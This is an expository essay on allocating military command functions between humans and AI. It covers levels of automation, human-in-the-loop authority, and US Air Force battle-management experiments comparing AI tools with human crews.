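# Dividing Military Command Functions Between Humans and AI: Allocation Logic, Authority and Trust

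## Command as a set of functions

Function allocation in military command is the division of command work between people and machines. A function is a distinct piece of work that a mission requires, such as classifying a radar track or choosing a weapon. Researchers have argued over how to divide functions since at least the 1950s, at first for air traffic control and aircraft cockpits. With AI, machines can now take on more functions, including interpreting a situation and proposing a plan, which commanders used to assign to their staff.

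Abbass (2019), in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, drew the older research together into a general scheme for dividing work between people and AI. Two years later, he and three co-authors warned in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson et al., 2021) that a military force that hands functions to AI mainly to gain speed may become easier to break.

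### Command, control and the decision loop

Armed forces use "command and control" to mean both the exercise of authority over assigned forces and the process and means of exercising it. This wording follows Australian doctrine as it stood in the Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* (2019), though *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) has since replaced the underlying doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines the term similarly, as a properly designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission. NATO's usage is less settled. *Mapping of C2* (2020), from NATO's command and control centre of excellence (NATO C2COE), found only one definition that the allies had agreed on, in a glossary for communication and information systems rather than in doctrine.

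The Australian concept draws an unusually sharp distinction between command and control. A commander decides what a force is to achieve. A controller works out how to achieve it by coordinating ships, aircraft and units, and need not hold a command. For the period beyond 2035, the concept already makes a coarse allocation, in which machines are expected to do some of the controlling while command remains "a fundamentally human function".

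Accounts of how commanders decide usually go back to Colonel John Boyd, an American officer who described conflict as a contest between decision cycles. In his observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop, a commander gathers information, interprets it, chooses and acts, then observes what the action has changed. Boyd's diagram in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* is more complex than these four steps. It shows feedback to observation from the later steps, and its orientation box includes cultural traditions, previous experience and new information, which all affect how the commander interprets the facts.

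Boyd held that, other things being equal, the side that completes the loop faster wins. Simpson and colleagues accept this as a theory of winning and losing but object to it as a design for a command system. The loop omits planning, criteria for when a commander should stop, and the delays found in every real organisation, so in their words it "overly accentuates speed as the aim". They prefer a later version by the researcher Berndt Brehmer, the dynamic OODA loop, which makes the delays and the separate functions explicit.

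The criticism applies more to the popular version of the OODA loop than to Boyd's own work. An essay from the operations-research society INFORMS (2010) calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification of his work, and adds that he abhorred over-simplifications. The popular version still has influence. The U.S. Air Force gives the purpose of any decision cycle as making decisions "with advantageous speed". Anyone who judges a command system on speed alone will count each human step as a delay, which largely settles in advance how to divide functions between humans and AI.

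### A missile-defence battery in five functions

Designers who want to allocate functions first have to list them. Abbass does this for driving: somebody or something must observe the road, work out where the car is, detect hazards, plan the next position, set the speed and steer. A missile-defence battery, a unit with a radar, launchers and a stock of interceptor missiles, allows a similar list with five entries:

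1. Detect an object in the air.
2. Classify it, for instance as a ballistic missile, a drone or an airliner.
3. Rank the threats, so that the most dangerous comes first.
4. Assign an interceptor to each threat that the battery means to engage.
5. Authorise firing.

Armed forces already divide their work this way. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes a US Air Force experiment on a single function, "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon against an already identified target. Developers watched battle management crews do the job unaided, built AI tools for it, and then compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. This is only the fourth function in the battery, so a commander could infer little from a good score about whether the same software should classify tracks.

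Authority can also be divided. US Air Force doctrine allows an air commander to delegate identification, commit and engagement authorities, in whole or in part, to a ground control centre or a radar aircraft. A crew might therefore be authorised to declare a track hostile but still need permission before anyone fires on it.

The battery example shows clearly how a division of work operates, but it is a weaker guide to how much of a campaign should be divided in the same way. Simpson and colleagues reserve "military command and control" for the theatre level, where a commander allocates forces across a whole campaign, and they exclude small units and single vehicles. A theatre commander also has to judge whether starting a battle is a proportionate response at all, which none of the five functions covers.

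### Ability and authority

Abbass breaks a decision into four components. Sense-making turns data into an understanding of the situation. Decision-making selects an action. Execution ability is the means to carry out the action, and execution authority is the permission to do so. He considers an AI system autonomous only when it has all four.

His example is a bank loan. One kind of software studies the applicant and recommends a decision, which a loan officer can accept or reject. An autonomous loan agent gathers the information, analyses the borrower's risk, settles the amount, enters the loan in the bank's system and authorises it. If the bank withdraws only the agent's permission to authorise loans, its code and its access to the bank's records stay the same. The agent is still technically able to issue the loan, but an officer must approve it first, so the officer again has a role in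 the decision.

Execution ability and execution authority therefore change by different means. Engineers have to build and test ability, which takes months or years. A commander can withdraw authority with one order, or grant it, even to a machine that does the work badly. US Air Force doctrine makes a similar distinction for people, listing authority, capability and capacity as separate things that a subordinate commander needs before taking control of operations. It also warns that a subordinate with too little authority may be tempted to exceed it, and that one with too much may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

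Abbass tabulates who might hold each of the four components. He rates human control as "absolute" when a human holds all four and as none when an AI does. He rates it as low when the AI makes sense of the situation, decides and can execute while a human keeps only the authority, because a human who cannot see the AI's reasons does not understand what he or she is approving. He also rates it as low when the AI understands, decides and authorises while a human does the physical work.

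Assigning each of the four components to either a human or a machine gives sixteen combinations, but the table lists only seven. It omits an ordinary arrangement in a missile battery, in which an officer reads the radar picture, picks the interceptor and gives the order, and a machine does the launching. This could count as absolute control if the launcher is considered a tool, but Abbass gives no rule for when a machine stops being a tool and starts to hold a component. He concedes that the table is coarse, since it gives each component wholly to one side, whereas designers normally divide the work more finely. The five functions of the battery are an attempt at that finer division.

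### Automation, autonomy and their levels

The same distinction between ability and authority separates automation from autonomy, which many writers use interchangeably. Abbass defines the level of automation as the machine's capability, or how much of a task it can do, and the level of autonomy as its opportunity, or how much freedom and authority people give it. He considers how well the two match to be the core of trust. A battery computer that could run an entire engagement but is only allowed to display tracks has high automation and low autonomy.

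Autonomy in this sense applies to people and other machines as well as to AI. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* describes it with two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A person who may take an action only when ordered to has low autonomy for that action, however skilled they are. A spacecraft that puts itself into a protective "safe mode" when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that one purpose, even if its software is simple.

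Researchers have long tried to place such arrangements on a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed the best-known one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, in their work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels. At Level 3 the computer suggests an option, which the human need not follow. At Level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At Level 6 it selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". At Level 10 it does the whole job if it decides the job needs doing, and it also decides whether to tell the human.

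Mica Endsley, a specialist in how operators keep track of a situation, proposed a scale of twelve levels, with more steps at the lower end, where the machine helps people see the situation but leaves the decisions to them. At Level 2, information cueing, the battery's screen would highlight important tracks and remove clutter. Level 8 is management by consent, close to Sheridan's Level 5. At Level 11, management by exception, the system acts and the human can intervene, while at Level 12 the human cannot. Such scales were meant to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. Endsley and Kaber (1999) observed in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that engineers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine, and that intermediate levels offered a way to keep operators involved.

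The scales have a flaw that matters for command, which is that they measure authority as well as capability. A system can move from Sheridan's Level 5 to Level 6 without gaining any skill. The same software picks the same interceptor, and the only change is that the officer's silence now counts as consent. Abbass uses the scale to describe capability, but this change is in authority. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) instead defines level of automation as the amount of control or authority that a system receives for a given function, which is nearly what Abbass means by autonomy. Readers of both literatures have to check which quantity each author means.

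Other critics, including Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, go further. The National Academies committee reports their complaints that the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Endsley and David Kaber reply that levels can change during a task, and that designers must decide who does what whether or not they like the scale. Their reply seems right for one function at one moment, but it is much less convincing when someone assigns a single level to a whole weapon system. *Designing by Degree*, a recent study of an uncrewed naval vessel, tested three design patterns with domain experts, and the one they found most realistic used different levels at different stages of the decision cycle.

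### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly skips the levels and describes the human as in, on or out of the loop. The levels give these terms a usable meaning. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot act without a human decision, which covers Sheridan's Levels 1 to 5 and Endsley's management by consent. A human is on the loop when the machine acts unless somebody stops it, as at Sheridan's Level 6 and in Endsley's management by exception. A human is out of the loop when nobody can stop the action before it happens, as at Sheridan's Levels 7 to 10 and Endsley's Level 12.

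Sheridan's phrase "in plenty of time" sets a condition that people who say "on the loop" often omit. If the battery's computer announces a launch two seconds beforehand, the officer has a formal veto but in practice learns of the shot after it is fired, as at Level 7.

American policy uses different labels. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in US weapons, classifies those weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the directive's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a rule. The department requires designs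 that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### One label, two jobs

Even with a firm definition, "human in the loop" leaves a great deal open. Consider two ways of running the missile-defence battery.

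| Function | Operator-led battery | Approval-only battery |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | Machine | Machine |
| Classify it | Human | Machine |
| Rank the threats | Human | Machine |
| Assign an interceptor | Machine | Machine |
| Authorise firing | Human | Human |

Both batteries need a human's approval to fire, so each has a human in the loop and firing is at Sheridan's Level 5. The columns differ in two rows.

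The officer in the operator-led battery classifies each track by its speed, height and course, then ranks the dangerous ones. When the machine proposes an interceptor for the third track, she knows why that track is on the list because she put it there. She can manage three objects this way but perhaps not thirty, because the first may arrive while she is still classifying the tenth.

In the approval-only battery, the officer has little to do for hours, then must approve or reject a recommendation to use a particular interceptor against a track the machine has classified as hostile. Thirty objects need not overload the machine, but the officer's approval now depends on the machine's classification. If the machine has mistaken an airliner for a missile, the interceptor it proposes may be an excellent choice against a missile, and nothing about that choice will reveal the error. To reject the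 recommendation with good reason, the officer would have to redo the classification in the time left, after hours of watching a screen. The National Academies committee links this kind of monitoring to a weaker grasp of the situation, and expects the problem to be worst where AI handles a whole function from gathering data to acting.

A NATO working group, whose conclusions the same committee reports, held that meaningful control requires more than freedom to choose. The human also needs the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The officer who only approves has the freedom to choose, but whether he understands the situation depends on what the screen shows him and how long he can look at it, which the phrase "in the loop" does not specify.

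A battery can also move from one column to another. If a large raid begins and the officer in the operator-led battery falls behind, handing classification and ranking to the machine would turn her battery into the approval-only one within seconds, with the same crew and equipment. Abbass asks three questions of any allocation. The first is what rule assigns a function to a human or a machine, and whether that rule holds for the whole mission or allows a change like this one. The second is who or what does the allocating, which might be the designer years earlier, the officer under attack, or software that monitors her workload. The third is who may authorise the change, since an officer or a program that detects the need for it does not automatically have permission to make it.

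## Fixed allocation: giving each function to the better performer

The simplest way to divide a missile-defence battery's work between the crew and the computer is to fix the division before the battery deploys. Engineers decide which functions the computer will perform, write the software, and train the crew to do the rest. This is static allocation, in which the division stays the same whether or not the battery is under attack. Abbass lists three rules, taken from Rouse and Rouse, that a designer can use to allocate functions this way.

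Under comparison allocation, the designer gives each function to the better performer, human or machine. Under leftover allocation, engineers automate every function they can and leave the rest to people. Under economic allocation, a function stays with a human if automating it would cost more than it is worth, even where the technology exists.

### Three rules applied to one battery

A hypothetical air-defence battery sits on the coast near an airport, where only a few tracks appear on most days. In trials, its software ranks threats better than the officer does, because it calculates every track's time to impact at once. The officer is better at classifying tracks, because she can check a doubtful one against a flight plan or call the pilot by radio.

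| Function | Comparison | Leftover | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify it | Human | Machine | Human |
| Rank the threats | Machine | Machine | Human |
| Assign an interceptor | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Authorise firing | Human | Machine | Human |

Under the leftover rule, the machine runs the whole battery. It also holds the authority to fire, since a program can send a launch signal as easily as an officer can press a button. If law or policy forbids this, the restriction comes from outside the rule. A designer who follows the rule strictly gives the machine execution authority once engineering makes that possible, without ever deciding whether the machine ought to have it.

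On cost grounds, ranking goes back to the officer, which produces the operator-led battery described earlier. She has to be on duty anyway and can rank three tracks in a few seconds, so the software saves nothing. The costs are harder to compare for classification. Suppose an improved classifier would add $4 million a year to the battery's budget and prevent one serious error every ten years, or $40 million for each error avoided. That is too much to spend to save one interceptor, but well worth it to avoid shooting down a full airliner. A designer therefore cannot apply the economic rule until someone has assigned a dollar value to the error.

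The comparison column is weakest in its last row, because nobody can tell who authorises better without first deciding what a good authorisation is. If it means firing at every real missile and at nothing else, a trial could measure it, and the machine might score higher. If it also means judging whether a doubtful target is worth the risk to the people underneath, a trial has no set of correct answers to score against.

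Many people still begin allocating functions by comparing how well humans and machines perform them. In July 2026, Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators and said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026).

### Fitts's list

The comparison rule goes back to air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) planned a long-range research programme for the US Air Navigation Development Board. The ten psychologists held that any decision to build a piece of equipment depends on the answer to the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" Their answer included eleven statements, which engineers came to call Fitts's list after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

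| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | Machines surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
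| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

By this list the officer would classify tracks, because that means perceiving patterns, and a computer would assign the interceptors, because that is mostly calculation. Humans have since lost several of the advantages in the left-hand column. Computers now store far more than people do, machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, and software recognises many images and sounds better than a person can. Fitts and his co-authors partly expected this, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. A designer who had fixed a division of labour based on the 1951 columns would have had to replace it several times by now.

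The rest of the report is more cautious than the list. It advises "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. It predicts that a pilot who relies on the autopilot will lose some skill in manual flying. Its authors thought people were such poor monitors that they suggested giving machines the main responsibility for monitoring. They also recommended active jobs for human operators over passive ones, and the officer in the approval-only battery has almost exactly the job they advised against.

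They also saw that a comparison needs a measure of success. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, said the choice of that measure was "at the core" of the enterprise. Air traffic control had a good measure in the number of aircraft using the runway without collisions, because the runway is the bottleneck. A commander deciding how to spread forces across a campaign has no measure that is as easy to count.

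Fitts lost confidence in his own list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". But when Older and colleagues gathered practitioners' opinions in 1997, they found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation method. Researchers are still testing it. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on how a person and a robot should share a physical task that involves controlling both position and force.

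### A level for each stage

Half a century after the list, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a procedure that starts with the human operator rather than with which performer scores better. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* sorts functions into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer picks a level of automation for each class separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the battery, detection is acquisition, classification and ranking are analysis, choosing an interceptor is selection, and launching it is implementation. The designer might automate detection and launching almost completely, analysis partly, and selection very little.

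The designer then checks how each proposed level would affect human performance. These effects are the primary criteria, and the most important are those on mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The designer next considers secondary criteria, including the automation's reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the parts fit together.

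For classification, the designer might first propose that the software label every track while the officer keeps the power to override it. This would reduce her workload, but she may lose her grasp of the situation, stop checking the labels and, after a year, no longer be able to classify a difficult track unaided. The designer then tries a lower level of automation, in which the software labels the easy tracks and passes the doubtful ones to her, and assesses the same four effects again. The designer considers how often the software is wrong, and how serious the consequences of an error would be, only after these effects look acceptable.

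Under the comparison rule, the software's performance in trials determines the allocation. Parasuraman and colleagues' model makes reliability a secondary criterion, so a designer could reject a classifier for its effect on the officer even if it had won every trial. The drawback is that the criteria are not weighted. The model is offered as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate, yet two careful designers could still disagree about how much skill to give up for a lighter workload. The model also has no separate stage for authority. It treats whether the officer must consent before a launch as a question of the level of automation, so authorising fire, the battery's fifth function, becomes part of the settings for the other functions.

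### Fifty-two choices

The US Air Force has split command into far more than four parts. Its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022, contains 52 subfunctions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, each one describes a specific choice that somebody makes during an operation and the information needed to make it. The subfunctions fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management, which means running a fight while it is under way, has 13.

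Brown reports in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that Zall wants the model to identify which tasks are "best suited for our machine teammates" and which need a person. He expects decisions that call for moral judgement to stay with people, so the comparison between human and machine applies only to the remaining tasks. The model is also meant to challenge the description of battle management as an "art", which Zall thinks stops the conversation before engineers can contribute.

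The Air Force has tested three of the 13 battle-management subfunctions. A crew first has to "perceive actionable entity", then "match effectors" (choose a weapon), and then "generate battle courses of action", which means working out everything else the operation needs, such as refuelling, escorts and timing. Each step after the first uses the result of the previous one.

The boundaries between these steps have moved. In DefenseScoop's 2025 account, "perceive actionable entity" means determining whether an object of interest should become a target. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley defines it for a 2026 experiment as recommending what actions to take against a target. The software helps decide what is a target only under the earlier definition, since the later one applies after somebody has already decided. This difference matters a lot to anyone who wants a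 human to make that decision, and a good score under one definition would be weak evidence of performance under the other.

### Testing the rule on staff work

The Air Force tests its subfunctions in two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the usual design. Battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, first work through a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. Software teams watch them, write code for one subfunction, and test it in further runs while the crews point out problems.

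The baseline always comes first in this design, so by the final runs the crews have had up to two weeks more practice at this kind of problem. Some of any improvement may come from that practice rather than from the software. Practice could hardly explain a change from minutes to seconds, but it could account for part of a modest gain in quality.

The first DASH, in April 2025, tested "perceive actionable entity" (Executive Gov, 2025). The Air Force later said that AI had made the work seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

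DASH 2, the "match effectors" experiment, followed in July with six companies and one Air Force team. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports recommendations in less than ten seconds, 30 times more options than human-only teams produced, and accuracy on par with human performance. A single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

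It is hard to say exactly how much faster the machines were. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a sixteen-fold figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In the same article, an airman said the unaided process took about ten minutes, which would make the machines sixty times faster if they took ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people had produced three plans in 16 minutes and the AI ten in about eight seconds, a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. These figures probably measure different things. All of them indicate that the machines were much faster, but a designer should not rely on the exact ratio.

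The tools also generate more options than a battle manager can read in the middle of a fight. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid. The battle manager will look at the top of the ranked list, so she needs to know how often the first few entries are sound. The Air Force's published results for DASH 2 do not include that rate.

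Claude was less positive about quality than the official account. He said in September 2025 that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). This is consistent with "on par with human performance", since human crews also produce plans that fail. But he described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which a reader who doesn't know sensors would miss. He concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

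Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some runs had produced wrong decisions because the Air Force never gave the software any weather variables. A human planner would have considered the weather without prompting. Such omissions generally make it hard to compare humans and machines function by function, because people also use information that designers didn't think to give the machine. Adding weather data fixes this error, but the next omission will go unnoticed until a plan goes wrong.

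### Ninety-seven against forty-eight

The strongest result for the comparison rule came from DASH 3 in September 2025. American, Canadian and British operators and the software generated courses of action for the same kinds of problem, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

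A designer who took this result at face value and followed the comparison rule would give course-of-action generation to the machine, but Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress, which had no effect on the software.

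Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. People forgot or misremembered details under pressure, whereas the best tools retained everything. This advantage reverses Fitts's entry on long-term storage and recall, which favoured humans. But the company that scored 97% had converted all the data and rewritten the narrative guidance beforehand so that its software could use them. That human work contributed to the software's result, and staff in a real operation may not have time for it.

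The comparison is also between the best machine and the typical human. Seven teams entered software, and Henley's account gives no scores for the six that lost. The winner of seven will usually look better than an average entrant, partly through luck, and the Air Force did not report how its best crew performed. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, but the tool was singled out after the results were known, and a buyer choosing among such tools beforehand should expect a smaller gap.

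Other details fit this reading. Staff entered weather into the scenario by hand, as airfield closures and delays, because the simulation could not handle it fully. The organisers watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, and saw none. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That is compatible with 97% viability, since a workable plan can still need finishing, but it suggests that the crews treated the plans as drafts.

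People might still have lost a fairer contest. The best software probably generates plans of this sort faster and more reliably than a tired, inexperienced crew facing an unfamiliar problem, and crews in war are often tired and facing unfamiliar problems. The published results don't yet include a comparison with experienced joint planners using their own classified networks and data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

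### From one function to a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of the steps in an event called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Tools from different companies handled "perceive actionable entity", "match effectors" and "generate battle courses of action" in turn, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. The data analysis was still under way in July, when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported Ohlund's view that early trends pointed to much faster decisions. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time. His comparison has the practice problem described above, and it measures output rather than quality.

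A chain of functions can be less accurate than any single function in it. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97% each, a chain of 13 steps would be right about 67% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a person or a later tool can catch some of them. But a mistake at the start, such as identifying the airliner as a missile, can also pass unnoticed through every later step.

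The most recent DASH, which the department announced on 8 September 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*; Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). The laboratory's lead scientist reported that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental resources. Neither account includes accuracy figures for people and machines.

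Ohlund says the series is moving towards ambiguous problems, in which operators must decide "when there is no perfect answer". This makes the scenarios more like command, but also harder to score. The 97% in DASH 3 depended on someone being able to judge whether a plan was viable. Where experienced officers would disagree about which plan is better, there is no better performer to select under the comparison rule.

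If a tool matches weapons to targets as accurately as a crew and does so in seconds, a commander has good reason to let it draft the list of pairings, provided that the problems resemble those in the trial and the data are as clean. That result covers only one subfunction, so it gives her no reason to let the tool decide what counts as a target or to change who holds authority. Ohlund notes that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to execute a space or cyber effect, and prepares options for a general who does. Faster software lets the battle manager prepare more options but does not change who can authorize them.

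The software may still narrow the general's choice, because she sees only the options at the top of its menu. To address this kind of problem, *Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* proposes that designers not only divide the functions but also mark the decision points, where a person or machine has a choice of action, and the responsibility points, where they identify the consequences of their decisions. In the MASH chain, the ranking of options would count as a decision point that comes well before the general receives the menu and that a table of scores would not reveal.

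### What automation does to the remaining work

Nehemiah Jordan made an early criticism of the comparison rule in 1963. He argued that the more exactly designers describe a person in terms that suit a machine, the less they need the person, because someone can then build a machine to fit the description. DASH comes close to doing this. Developers watch battle managers at work and turn what they see into software, and Finney has described the eventual aim as getting a computer to do a human's work. A comparison that people win can therefore also serve as a specification for a tool that later outperforms them.

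Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002 and rejected the question of who does what. They disputed the assumption, which earlier writers had named the substitution myth, that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the work. Dekker later wrote that exploiting a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often in unanticipated ways. On this view, a designer cannot assign a function by comparing the officer's score with the machine's, because the assignment gives the officer a different job on which she has not been tested.

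The Air Force experiments offer evidence for both halves of Dekker's remark. During MASH the crews served as "expert evaluators", stress-testing the software's logic and looking for its limits. That job is hard when the errors are as subtle as those Claude described, and it draws on knowledge that people gain by making plans themselves. If the software makes all the plans, the next generation of evaluators may never acquire that knowledge. The experiments also produced a new strength. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop during DASH 2 that when he needed sensors on something, he automatically thought of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, and that working with the wider set of options had made him think about space, naval and cyber assets instead.

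Defenders of function allocation have answered Dekker and Woods on practical grounds. Gavan Lintern argued that researchers who abandon the question cannot expect engineers to take them seriously, and Thomas Sheridan observed that nobody had yet defined human-machine "cooperation" in usable terms. A software contract must specify what the software does, and the Air Force uses the results of its sprints to write such requirements. Fitts and his co-authors had also anticipated part of the criticism, warning about lost skills and failed takeovers fifty years before Dekker and Woods wrote.

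The defenders are right that designers need a list of functions and some way to assign them, but this does not answer the main criticism. Comparing the machine alone with the human alone, as the headline figures from DASH 3 do, cannot show how well the two will perform together once the human's job has become checking the machine's work. DASH 2 came closer because its final demonstrations compared crews with the tools to crews without them.

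Another objection is to treating the choice as a single scale, on which the human loses whatever the machine gains. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) separates the level of automation from the level of human control and aims for designs that are high on both. In the battery, software could classify and rank every track continuously while the officer sets the criteria, sees the reasons for each label and can move any track up or down the list. She would have more control over thirty tracks than if she had to classify each one by hand and reached only ten. The design depends on her having time to use these controls. If the first missile arrives in forty seconds, she cannot use most of them, and her high level of control is mostly nominal.

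### When the better performer changes

Two of Abbass's three objections to static allocation concern people. One is that all three static rules treat the human as another machine with a performance score and a price, so they can leave people with dull, demotivating leftover tasks. The other is that the designer decides the division, and the operator who has to work under it has no say.

His other objection is that neither the human nor the machine stays the better performer throughout a mission. An officer who classifies tracks well at a normal workload may classify them badly when thirty appear, and a machine that does well in ordinary conditions may be the wrong choice when an error would have severe consequences. Designers who want the division to change with conditions need adaptive allocation instead.

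Abbass concedes that a fixed division works for simple tasks in which everyone can see who should do what. Detection in the battery is one of these, since no officer would take it over from the radar. Course-of-action generation looks much less settled, even on the Air Force's own figures. The operators who scored 48% were stressed and working on unfamiliar problems, while the software that scored 97% used data its makers had cleaned beforehand. The ranking might reverse if the crew were planning a routine airstrike and the software had to work from unconverted spreadsheets. A static allocation based on the September scores would still assign the task to the software, and the crew would have no procedure for taking it back.

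## Allocation logic: when a function should change hands

A battery that can re-divide its work during a raid needs a rule for when a function should pass from a human to a machine or back. Abbass calls this rule the automation allocation logic. The person or program that applies it is the allocation agent. In the operator-led battery, the logic might give classification to the computer when the officer falls behind and return it to her once she has caught up. For this to work, the designer has to specify something the system can observe and the value at which a given function changes hands.

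### From symbiosis to the cockpit

Abbass traces adaptive allocation to M. L. Babcock's doctoral thesis on adaptive automation (1960) and P. C. Berry's study of decision-making (1961). In his part of Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), the psychologist Raja Parasuraman starts instead with the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. Machines at the time mostly took over physical work, so a computer that shared a person's decisions was still largely a proposal.

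Working software followed in the 1970s. A University of Illinois team built a simulated twin-jet fighter for the US Air Force's Avionics Laboratory, and a program that could detect and correct failures such as an engine fire or a fuel imbalance. *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations* (Chien, Davis and colleagues, 1975) describes the system, which the team demonstrated in February 1975. William Rouse, whose later papers did much to define adaptive allocation, was one of the contributors.

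The team worried that the pilot and the computer would both react to the same failure and make "jointly counterproductive" decisions. Having the computer ask the pilot what he was doing might have made more work for him than it saved, so they tried to have the computer infer it. For example, if the main program detected a fire in the right engine, a second program checked whether the pilot had throttled back that engine, switched off its fuel pump or closed its valves. It took any of these actions as a sign that he was dealing with the fire. If he had done none of them, the program checked how well he was steering, on the theory that a pilot steers less well while hunting for a fault.

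Raw steering error was a poor measure, because turbulence and changes of course increase it too. The team therefore fitted a simple equation to the aircraft's pitch and bank angles:

angle now = angle one step ago + K × length of step × error 0.2 seconds ago

Here K is the strength of the pilot's corrections, and 0.2 seconds is his assumed reaction time. K should stay within a known range while he gives steering his full attention, so a value outside that range suggested he was busy with something else. Chien and colleagues called the method "rather elementary", but it already had the main parts of later systems: an estimate of the person's state, and a machine that adjusts its own work to that estimate.

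Rouse recalled that pilots' comments on adaptive automation in 1974–75 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", as quoted in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). That report, written for the US Navy, conceded that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated its benefits in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit. The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which adapts its help to the context of a helicopter mission, later passed simulator and flight tests, according to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007).

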